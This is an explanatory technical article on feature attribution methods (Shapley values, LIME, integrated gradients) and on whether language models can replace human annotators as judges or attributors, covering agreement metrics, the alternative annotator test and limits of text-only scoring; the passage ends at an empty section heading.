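# Language models as judges of feature attribution: can they replace human annotators?

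## What feature attribution is and what it can be checked against

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model. They divide the model's input into parts, called input features, and score each one by how much it contributed to the output. An input feature may be a word, a sentence, a section of a prompt or a column of a table. The full set of scores is called the feature attribution, and the model that produced the output is called the explained model. Programmers use attributions to debug a model, decide how far to trust one of its answers, or find instructions in a prompt that had no effect.

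The established methods compute the scores from the model being explained, either by running it on altered inputs or by using its internal calculations. Some researchers now ask a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text in response to written instructions, to assign or rate the scores. They reason that LLMs often agree with people on other assessment tasks, so an LLM might replace the human annotators who would otherwise mark which parts of an input mattered. This can fail if the LLM disagrees with people, or if it agrees with them but both are wrong about the model being explained.

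Suppose a programmer gives a coding model a prompt of three sentences. The first, "Write a function that sorts a list of names," states the task. The second, "Treat capital and small letters alike," adds a constraint. The third, "The museum opens at nine on Sundays," is irrelevant. Each sentence is one input feature. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) divides coding prompts in much this way, because developers can do little with scores spread over hundreds of word fragments. Grouping also saves computation, since a prompt of 200 fragments has 2²⁰⁰ possible subsets but only 256 when it is cut into 8 features.

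One way to score the sentences is to delete some of them, run the coding model on the rest, and measure how similar the new code is to the code from the full prompt, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Suppose the similarity is 0.6 with the task alone, 0.2 with the constraint alone, and 1.0 with both. The museum sentence adds nothing to any combination, and an empty prompt scores 0. The separate scores for the task and the constraint add up to 0.8, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing the remaining 0.2.

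### How three methods get their scores

The Shapley value is one such rule. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of a coalition among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it a family of explanation methods called SHAP. For a feature $i$ in a set of features $F$, the score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

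where $v(S)$ is the value of the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to a group that lacks it. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In other words: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, note how much the value changes when $i$ arrives, and take the average.

Three sentences can arrive in six orders. The museum sentence never changes anything, so only the order of the other two matters.

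| Order of arrival | Number of orderings | Task adds | Constraint adds | Museum sentence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task before constraint | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Constraint before task | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average: the Shapley value | 6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The scores sum to 1.0, the value of the full prompt, and each useful sentence gets half of the extra 0.2. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores sum exactly to the output, an absent feature scores nothing, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. An exact calculation needs every subset of features, so most implementations estimate the average from a sample. The guarantees assume that the same input always produces the same output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025)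 point out in *llmSHAP* that language model output is random by design, so some ways of implementing the calculation lose some of the guarantees.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure. A program creates many variants of the input by deleting features at random and runs the explained model on each. It gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, then fits a linear model that may use only a limited number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. For the sorting prompt, a fit that weights all eight combinations of sentences equally gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. A fit that gives almost all the weight to the full prompt and the prompts with one sentence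 missing gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The coding model behaves identically in both cases, and only the definition of "close" differs. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes this kind of regression return exact Shapley values; LIME's usual weighting does not.

Integrated gradients requires access to the inside of the explained model, because it uses gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$ and accumulate the gradient of the output $F$ along the way:

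$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients scores sum to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate them. The scores can differ from Shapley values. Consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

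Such disagreement is common on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order. They conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent. There is therefore no single set of correct attributions to check a language model's scores against.

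### Three meanings of "this feature matters"

Choosing an attribution method also means choosing which question to answer, because "this feature matters" can mean different things. It can mean that the explained model's output changes when the feature does, that a person would cite the feature as a reason for the output, or that the feature predicts the outcome in the data, whether or not any particular model uses it.

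With the numbers above, the first two meanings pick out the same sentences, the task and the constraint. They would differ if the coding model ignored case whenever it sorted names, whatever the prompt. Deleting the constraint would then leave the code unchanged, but a programmer who read the prompt beside the code would naturally cite the constraint as the reason the code ignores case. Vitale and colleagues note that when a requirement gets a negligible score, the model may have overlooked it or may have satisfied it anyway. For the third meaning, suppose the prompt comes from the records of a museum whose staff mostly ask for functions that sort names. Across those records the museum sentence predicts a sorting function, although it has no effect on the code and nobody would give it as a reason.

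The same gaps occur in real models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word predicted the label and influenced the model's output, but it has nothing to do with either subject.

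Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe a feature that predicts the outcome without affecting the model's output. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, they fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They computed Shapley values in two ways. The first method, which fills in absent features without regard to those present, gave body mass index a score of zero. The second, which infers absent features from those present, gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues recommend the first method for someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change, since the bank's model determines the decision. They recommend the second for a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response,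 who cares little about any one model.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, so a test of it checks the explanation against what a person would cite. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning in reaching its output, so a test of it checks the explanation against what the output depends on. Neither test shows whether a feature predicts the outcome in the data, which has to be checked against data on outcomes.

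The usual plausibility test compares the high-scoring features with a human rationale, the words or passages that a person has marked as the reason for a label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets of such rationales in *ERASER*, but they warn that a match does not establish that the model relied on the marked passages. They test faithfulness by perturbation, which means changing the explained model's input and observing its output. They use two measures, neither of which depends on human opinion. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after removing the highlighted passages, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else. If an attribution for the sorting prompt highlights only the task, removing the task lowers the value from 1.0 to 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. Keeping only the task lowers it to 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.4. *Sentence-Level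 Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both measures to generated text. Other tests measure simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the output, or insert noise features, which are irrelevant passages that should score near zero.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests, because anyone who could tell by looking at an explanation whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject human-provided correct labels, because these reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done, and an explanation has to work for mistaken outputs as well. Showing that users perform better with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. In their example, a system highlights random content words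 when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. The same argument applies to a language model that reads only an input and an output. Its agreement with people, however close, is evidence only of plausibility.

Perturbation tests can mislead because a prompt with a sentence cut out may be unlike anything in the explained model's training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the change in output may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than the role of the missing feature. They require that an attribution predict the effect of a change and that training have prepared the model for such changes. Different tests can also give different results depending on the task and the model, so *Enhancing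 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. These are reasons to read a perturbation score with caution, although the score does come from the model being explained.

### What a language model would take over

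Human rationales take time and money to collect. When DeYoung and colleagues commissioned new ones, annotators spent about 5 minutes on a film review and 21 minutes on a Wikipedia passage with a yes-or-no question. Medical professionals spent 31 minutes on an article about a clinical trial, at an average cost of 13 dollars. Three people marked each of 199 Wikipedia passages, which comes to roughly 209 hours of work for one modest test set. But DeYoung and colleagues also cite research in which annotators who were already choosing a label could mark their reasons with little extra effort.

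People also differ in which words they mark. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance was 0.84 for the sentiment of film reviews, 0.64 for grammaticality and 0.46 for hate speech. The comparison slightly favours the first two tasks, for which pairs of people checked rationales that a language model had proposed. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) analysed the markings of 744 people in six groups defined by age and ethnicity. The groups differed in the words they marked even where all six had chosen the same label. For sentiment, the instructions asked for "supporting evidence"; for common-sense questions, they asked for words whose removal would lower the annotator's confidence. Both instructions concern the annotator's own judgement, not a model's.

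Instructions and expertise vary between annotation projects, as *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) acknowledges. The way annotators' markings are merged also matters. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares keeping every word that any annotator marked with keeping only the words that all of them marked, which produces two different "human" rationales from the same people. Annotators can also mark the same words for different reasons, according to *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of legal cases.

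A language model could take over either of two human jobs. An LLM judge rates, compares or labels something that already exists, such as a set of SHAP scores, in place of a human reviewer. An LLM attributor assigns the importance scores itself, in place of a human annotator. Vitale and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as an LLM attributor with zero-shot prompting (no worked examples). They took the idea from LLM judges and expected the scores to reflect how a human annotator would judge the features.

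*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training on human text and human feedback makes language models good at explanations that sound right to people, which is a reason to expect them to do better on plausibility than on faithfulness. The paper is about models that explain their own answers. An LLM attributor usually explains another model, so it has even less information about how the answer was produced. For the sorting prompt, it would receive the three sentences and the finished function, and might return scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the coding model ignores case by default, deleting the constraint would not change the function, but an LLM attributor or a careful programmer could only guess that from the prompt and the code.

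## How a language model judge is tested against human annotators

Researchers test whether an LLM can replace human annotators by giving both the same items and comparing their answers. Most report percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa or a rank correlation. These figures measure agreement with people, so they can show whether the LLM judges a feature attribution's plausibility as people do, but not whether the attribution is faithful to the model it explains.

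### Measuring agreement

Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 sentences from coding prompts as "mattered" or "did not matter". Each chooses "mattered" for 80 sentences. They both choose it for 70 and both reject it for 10, so their percentage agreement is 80%.

Some of that is luck. Two people who gave the same answers in the same proportions but at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

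$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If Ana and Ben had each used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

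An LLM that answers "mattered" for every sentence would agree with Ana on 80% of them, as often as Ben does, without distinguishing between sentences at all. Its kappa with Ana would be 0. Percentage agreement is therefore a poor guide when one label dominates, as it would in a set of prompts with few irrelevant sentences.

For scores, the usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each set of scores by ranks and compares the ranks. With $n$ items and no ties, it is

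$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. If Ana scores five sentences 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and an LLM gives them 7, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the top two sentences change places and the correlation is 0.9. An LLM that answered 96, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would get a perfect 1.0. It has the order right, but it credits the top sentence with 24 times as much as the next one, where Ana saw little difference.

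These figures mean little unless they are compared with how well people agree with each other on the same items. A kappa of 0.35 between an LLM and Ana would be poor if Ben reached 0.9 with her, but it is close to the 0.375 that he does reach. If people agree poorly with each other, an LLM that reaches the same level of agreement with them has only matched an unreliable standard.

### Agreement across twenty datasets

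Early studies were encouraging, including Zheng and colleagues' 2023 work on MT-Bench, in which people and LLMs compared pairs of chatbot conversations. A broader survey, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), found much more variation. The researchers assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged, and ran 11 LLMs on it. The LLMs received the annotators' original instructions where these were available. Where several people had judged each item, the researchers also measured how well individual annotators agreed with the group's combined judgement.

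The table gives some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had the highest average rank correlation and shared the highest average kappa.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning strategy used in a solution | kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of generated recipes | rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
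| Plausibility of a reply in a phone call | rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Quality of English–German translations | rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories and a rank correlation of 0.50 on tasks with graded scores. On recipes it did better than the human benchmark, which is possible because one annotator can disagree with the group's combined judgment more than an LLM does. The safety result is harder to explain. LLMs often failed to give a usable answer to safety questions, and Bavaresco and colleagues substituted random answers, but these pull kappa towards zero, not below it.

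Agreement also depended on the property being judged. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 came closest to people on acceptability and verbosity, and two open models from Mistral came closest on coherence and consistency. No model agreed well with people about how engaging a text was. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them worked examples, did not systematically improve agreement.

On graded tasks, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features of a text, which LLMs also pick up. The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-generated text. Both patterns matter for feature attribution when an LLM scores a coding prompt, because it needs to agree with programmers, who are experts, and the output it has to read is machine-generated code.

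The models in this survey are from 2024 or earlier, so the absolute figures probably understate what current models can do. The variation between tasks, however, persists in the 2026 results described below.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test for whether an LLM can replace human annotators. Kappa and correlation have no set threshold for making that decision. The test checks whether the LLM represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. Calderon et al. recommend using at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

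1. Leave out one annotator, $j$. For each item, score how well the LLM's answer matches the answers of the remaining annotators, and score the left-out annotator's answer in the same way. For labels, the score is the fraction of remaining annotators who gave the same label. For numbers, it is the root mean square distance from their numbers, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
2. On each item, credit whichever of the two scored higher, and credit both if they tie. Let $p^{\text{LLM}}_j$ be the share of items on which the LLM gets credit and $p^{\text{human}}_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ does.
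3. Allow the LLM a margin $\varepsilon$ because it is cheaper than a person, and test whether $p^{\text{LLM}}_j > p^{\text{human}}_j - \varepsilon$ by more than chance would explain. The usual test is a paired t-test, with a different test for fewer than 30 items.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. Compute the winning rate $\omega$, the share of annotators against whom the LLM succeeded. The LLM passes if $\omega \geq 0.5$.

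Suppose three programmers, Clara, Dev and Eva, label 100 new sentences. On one sentence, Clara, Dev and the LLM answer "mattered" and Eva answers "did not matter". When Eva is left out, the LLM matches both Clara and Dev and Eva matches neither, so only the LLM gets credit. When Clara is left out, she and the LLM each match Dev but not Eva, so both get credit.

Suppose the totals over all 100 sentences are these, with a margin of 0.15:

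| Left out | Only the LLM gets credit | Only the person gets credit | $p^{\text{LLM}}$ | $p^{\text{human}}$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 14 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.0006 |
| Dev | 10 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Eva | 2 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

For Clara, the average difference in credit (hers minus the LLM's) is −0.02, with a standard error of 0.051, so $t = (-0.02 - 0.15)/0.051 = -3.3$. After the correction, the LLM succeeds against Clara and Dev but not against Eva, who is rarely the odd one out. Its winning rate is therefore 2/3, and it passes.

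The number 12 appears in every row because, with two possible labels, a left-out person beats the LLM outright only when all three people agree and the LLM disagrees. This LLM passes even though it disagreed with all three people on 12 of the 100 sentences.

The result also depends heavily on the margin. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, none of the three comparisons is significant after the correction, and the winning rate drops from 2/3 to 0. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every LLM failed with a margin below 0.05 and almost every LLM passed with a margin above 0.3. They suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They allow the largest margin for experts because, they reason, expert time costs the most and experts are the most reliable comparison. The LLM therefore gets the most leeway where the human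 judgement is best, so a reader who sees "passed" also needs to know the margin and how well the annotators agreed.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. With zero-shot prompts, at least one LLM passed on eight of the datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where the experts agreed with each other on 66% of comparisons and GPT-4o matched the majority on 68%. In a dataset of skin lesion photographs, every LLM that could read images passed on questions about colour, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved results for nearly all the LLMs, while step-by-step reasoning worsened them in 45% of cases.

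In a dataset of rated summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave it about as often and passed the test for consistency, although its correlation with human scores over the whole dataset was only 0.12. The stronger models gave the top score about 30% of the time and did worse on the test. Calderon and colleagues think their test detects a real alignment here that correlation misses, and they propose a reweighting for such lopsided data. But as with the LLM that always answers "mattered", this is also a case where an LLM can pass by learning what people usually answer.

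They also prove that a perfect judge under the test always returns the annotators' majority label or, for numerical ratings, their average score. The test has no other standard of correctness, so if all the annotators are wrong about the model being explained, the perfect judge is wrong too.

### Judges of code and of model internals

The LLM attributor of Vitale and colleagues scores parts of coding prompts, so its closest precedent is the use of LLMs to annotate code. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu, Treude and Pradel, 2024) examines that use. Calderon and colleagues list the paper among studies that compared LLMs with people by conventional measures such as accuracy and correlation, which don't establish how much agreement is enough. Annotation also means labelling artifacts that already exist, so good agreement on those labels makes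 an LLM attributor for code worth trying but doesn't show whether it would work.

Some tests from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, are closer to explanation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature" to mean a unit inside a language model that may stand for a concept, rather than a part of the model's input. The researchers amplified one such unit, then each of two random ones, and collected the text the model wrote each time. GPT-4o mini received a description of the first unit and had to pick which of the three sets of text matched it. Three graduate students did the same task for 100 units. With a margin of 0.15, GPT-4o mini had a winning rate of 1 (p = 0.03).

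Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, validated LLM judges for two tasks, each with three annotators, 50 items and the same margin. In one, a small Gemini model read a text that had activated a neuron and chose which of five descriptions best explained why. Its winning rate was 2/3. In the other, a larger Gemini model chose the better of two descriptions, and its winning rate was 3/3. However, the judge's lead over people in average credit share was larger in the five-way task (0.89 against 0.81) than in the two-way task (0.897 against 0.885). The winning rate counts annotators and ignores the size of each win, so Calderon and colleagues advise against using it to rank judges.

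In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report less uniform results. A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together carry out a task. LLM agents examined small models whose circuits were already known, proposed what each component did, and planned experiments to check their proposals. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two people then rated this work. Khan and colleagues compared the lower of the two LLM ratings with the lower of the two human ratings. For ratings on a three-point scale, they used a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

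| What the judges rated | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between people and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the whole task | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Description of one component's role | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Soundness of the planned experiment | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The LLM judges' figure of 0.48 for soundness is low, but no worse than the 0.46 the two people reached. On a smaller set of items, the people reached 0.37 with each other, and individual LLM-person pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.59. Khan and colleagues left the soundness rating out of their benchmark's official measures because of this low agreement.

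The gap between the rows is plausibly due to whether the judges had a correct answer to compare with. For the two kinds of description, they had one, taken from the program that each small model implements. For an experiment, they had to work out for themselves whether the planned intervention would distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. An LLM attributor similarly has no correct attribution to compare with and must answer a causal question.

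### From choices to numbers

These judges either chose from a few options (one of three sets of texts, one of five descriptions, or the better of two) or gave a rating on a short scale. An attributor has to produce a number for every input feature, and the information is in the sizes of those numbers. A judge can make every choice correctly and still get the sizes wrong.

For the sorting prompt, suppose three programmers give the constraint about capital letters scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, an LLM gives it 0.10, and all four divide the remaining credit so that the task scores highest. Any test based on order or pairwise choices would show complete agreement, but the numerical version of the alternative annotator test would not. When the programmer who answered 0.30 is left out, the LLM's distance from the other two programmers is 0.28 and the left-out programmer's is 0.08, so the comparison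 favors the programmer.

A researcher could therefore validate an LLM attributor by asking several people to score the same features and applying the numerical version of the test. Passing would support the claim that the LLM's scores are as good a guide to human opinion as another person's, but it would not show whether the scores are accurate for the coding model. If that model ignores case by default, a perturbation test would give the constraint a score of 0. An attributor that answered 0 would do worse than all three programmers when tested against human opinion, while one that answered 0.35, their average, would get the best possible result.

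Passing a test on labels or pairwise choices shows that an LLM can recognise a description that fits or prefer the explanation people prefer. That is some reason to expect it to rank input features sensibly, but the sizes of its numerical scores for those features need to be compared with people's scores separately.

### Carrying a result to another dataset

A judge that does well on one dataset may not do well on another, even for the same kind of judgement. The clearest recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field, where "attribution" refers to whether a cited source supports a statement. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) audited eight automatic scorers on four datasets in which people had marked whether the evidence supported each sentence of an answer.

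Ding and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen supported sentence above an unsupported one, where chance is 0.5. A classifier trained to detect whether one text follows from another was the best scorer on a dataset of short claims, at 0.90, but fell to 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. BERTScore, which compares the word representations of two texts, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers. They then tried choosing, for each dataset, the scorer with the best average on the other three. The scorers chosen this way averaged 0.172 AUROC below the best scorer for each dataset, which was worse than using one fixed scorer throughout.

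An LLM judge performed more consistently than those eight scorers, none of which are LLM judges. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets and stayed above chance on all of them. However, it was not the best scorer on every dataset, it cost about 100 times as much, and 15% of its answers contained no usable score.

Agreement with human labels varied by dataset. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 annotate 160 of the items. On the short claims, Claude matched the human label 93% of the time and GPT-5.4 matched it 88% of the time. On a dataset of expert questions, the rates fell to 58% and 63%. All eight automatic scorers were also weak on that dataset, so the human labels may be partly responsible for the low agreement. Overall, the two LLMs had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people, so researchers still need to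 check LLM annotations against human ones even when two LLMs agree.

Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately. With five domains and three annotators in each, researchers would make 15 comparisons, apply one correction for multiple comparisons across all of them, and report how many of the five domains the LLM passes in. If an LLM attributor passed on film reviews, that would be weak evidence that it would pass on coding prompts, where the features are different and so are the people who can judge them.

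### The circularity objection

Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that using LLMs to judge other LLMs is circular and therefore invalid. A judge that shares training data, biases or design with the system it evaluates may reward an answer for sounding like an LLM, whether or not it helps the person who asked. On this view, a stronger judge does not solve the problem, because the same approach still produces and grades the answers. The worry also applies to an LLM attributor that explains another LLM. Its scores may reflect assumptions that both models learned from similar text, which a reader could mistake for insight into the explained model.

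Researchers can check a judge for bias by comparing its answers with those of people who answered independently, as the alternative annotator test requires. A judge that favors LLM-like answers would then disagree with annotators who do not share that preference. However, Bavaresco and colleagues point out that LLMs and people may also agree because similar biases affect both, and comparing their answers cannot reveal when this is the case.

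Another reply is to use judges from different companies. Khan and colleagues did this and found that, on task descriptions, each judge rated the agent built on its own model slightly higher than the other judge did, but the ranking of the four agents did not change. That is reassuring about crude favouritism, but using different companies' models does not make the judges independent, since Ding and colleagues' two LLMs agreed much more closely with each other than with people.

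Dietz proposes dividing the work differently. People list the pieces of information that a good answer must contain before they see any suggestion from an LLM. The LLM then only checks which of those pieces appear in each answer. The order matters because people who see a machine's proposal first tend to approve it. The same concern applies to the machine-proposed rationales in *LIME-LLM*. Dietz describes a prototype but reports no measurements of whether it improves evaluations.

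If this remedy were applied to feature attribution, people would decide which parts of the input matter, and the LLM would only find the matching parts in other inputs. The LLM would no longer do an attributor's main job, and the standard would still be human opinion. Unlike many judgements of answer quality, attributions can be checked without relying on the opinions of annotators or the LLM judge, because perturbation tests measure how the explained model responds when parts of the input are changed.

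## Asking a language model to divide importance among features

Vitale and colleagues built their LLM attributor as a baseline for their own method, FeatureSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting features and rerunning the model being explained. The attributor needs far fewer model calls, because one request to GPT-5-mini replaces all the reruns.

### The prompt and the reason for it

The attributor's instructions assign GPT-5-mini the role of an analyst of code features. It receives the original prompt, the explained model's output and the list of features, but no other information about the explained model, not even its name. It must give each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the scores must sum to exactly 1.

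For coding prompts, another LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, uses worked examples to split the prompt into passages, which serve as the features. A check confirms that the passages, joined in order, reproduce the original text. For code summarisation, a parser splits the code into its top-level statements instead. FeatureSHAP scores the same features, so differences between the two sets of scores come from the scoring and not from how the input was divided.

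The instructions define a score as a feature's contribution to "the meaning captured in the model output", with high scores for features essential to understanding what the code does. FeatureSHAP instead measures a feature's causal effect on the output. Under the attributor's definition, the sentence about capital letters in the sorting prompt deserves a substantial score even if the coding model ignores case by default, so an attributor could follow its instructions perfectly and still disagree with FeatureSHAP.

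Vitale and colleagues wanted a harder comparison than random scores for a test in which the irrelevant features look realistic, so they used scores from GPT-5-mini. They expected these to resemble a human annotator's scores, based on three studies of LLMs as judges of software artifacts. Nobody scored the same features by hand, so the paper does not measure how closely GPT-5-mini's scores match a programmer's.

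### What a scorer that reads only text can know

The attributor takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns scores $g(x, y)$. If two coding models both answer $x$ with $y$, the attributor receives the same text for both, so it must return the same scores, or the same distribution of scores if its answers vary at random. The two models' Shapley values can differ, because they also depend on how each model responds to parts of the prompt. A prompt with eight features has 256 subsets of features, and the attributor receives the output for only one of them.

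Suppose model A is the coding model from the earlier example and model B ignores case whenever it sorts names. B produces nothing useful when given the constraint without a task. The museum sentence affects neither model. The table shows how similar each model's code is to the code it writes for the full prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the task alone | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Output with the constraint alone | 0.2 | 0 |
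| Output with both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of the task | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of the constraint | 0.3 | 0 |

If both models write the same function for the full prompt, an attributor has to give the constraint one score for both. The correct score is 0.3 for A and 0 for B, so the errors of any single score add up to at least 0.3. A score of 0.15, for example, is off by 0.15 for each model. Neither a more capable LLM nor a person reading the same text can avoid this error.

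The argument leaves open how often models that give the same output differ in this way, so it does not show that text-only scores are usually bad. If nearly all coding models treat a certain kind of prompt alike, an LLM that knows how coding models usually behave could score it accurately without running anything. The LLM minimizes its expected squared error by returning the average of the correct scores over all the models that might have produced the output, weighted by how likely each one is.

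Extra information helps if it narrows down those models. The explained model's name might do so if the LLM has read about how that model behaves. The output can help too. If the sorting function contained a variable for opening hours, the museum sentence would almost certainly have influenced it. The function's case-insensitive comparison is weaker evidence, because A and B both write it. To distinguish A from B, an LLM would need access to both models so that it could run each again without the constraint.

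### What the sum-to-one rule hides

Because the attributor's scores must sum to 1, they can be compared directly with FeatureSHAP's, which Vitale and colleagues also scale to sum to 1. But the scores then don't show how much the features matter in total.

Unscaled Shapley values sum to the difference between the value of the full prompt and the value of an empty one. That difference is 1 in the sorting example, but it can be much smaller. Here are three possible coding models, each given a prompt of three sentences:

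| How the model behaves | Shapley values | Scores that sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting any sentence ruins the output | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Deleting the task lowers similarity from 1 to 0.95, and nothing else has any effect | 0.05, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The model writes the same code whatever the prompt contains | 0, 0, 0 | No correct answer |

In the last case, every feature should score 0, but the attributor still has to distribute a total of 1. An even split would be a natural choice, and it would give the same scores as for the model that needs every sentence. In the middle case, a sentence that barely affects the code gets the highest possible score.

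The rule also makes the meaning of a score depend on the number of features. If all the features in a prompt are essential and equally important, each gets 0.5 when there are two and 0.1 when there are ten. A score of 0.1 can therefore mean that a feature is essential in a prompt with ten features but marginal in a prompt with two, so a programmer can't use a fixed cutoff to decide which instructions to delete.

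The lower limit of 0 causes a separate problem, because a Shapley value can be negative when a feature pushes the output the other way. The instructions given to GPT-5-mini put misleading features at the bottom of the scale with less relevant ones. If the model follows them, a low score does not show whether a feature had no effect or a harmful one.

### Scores from feature names alone

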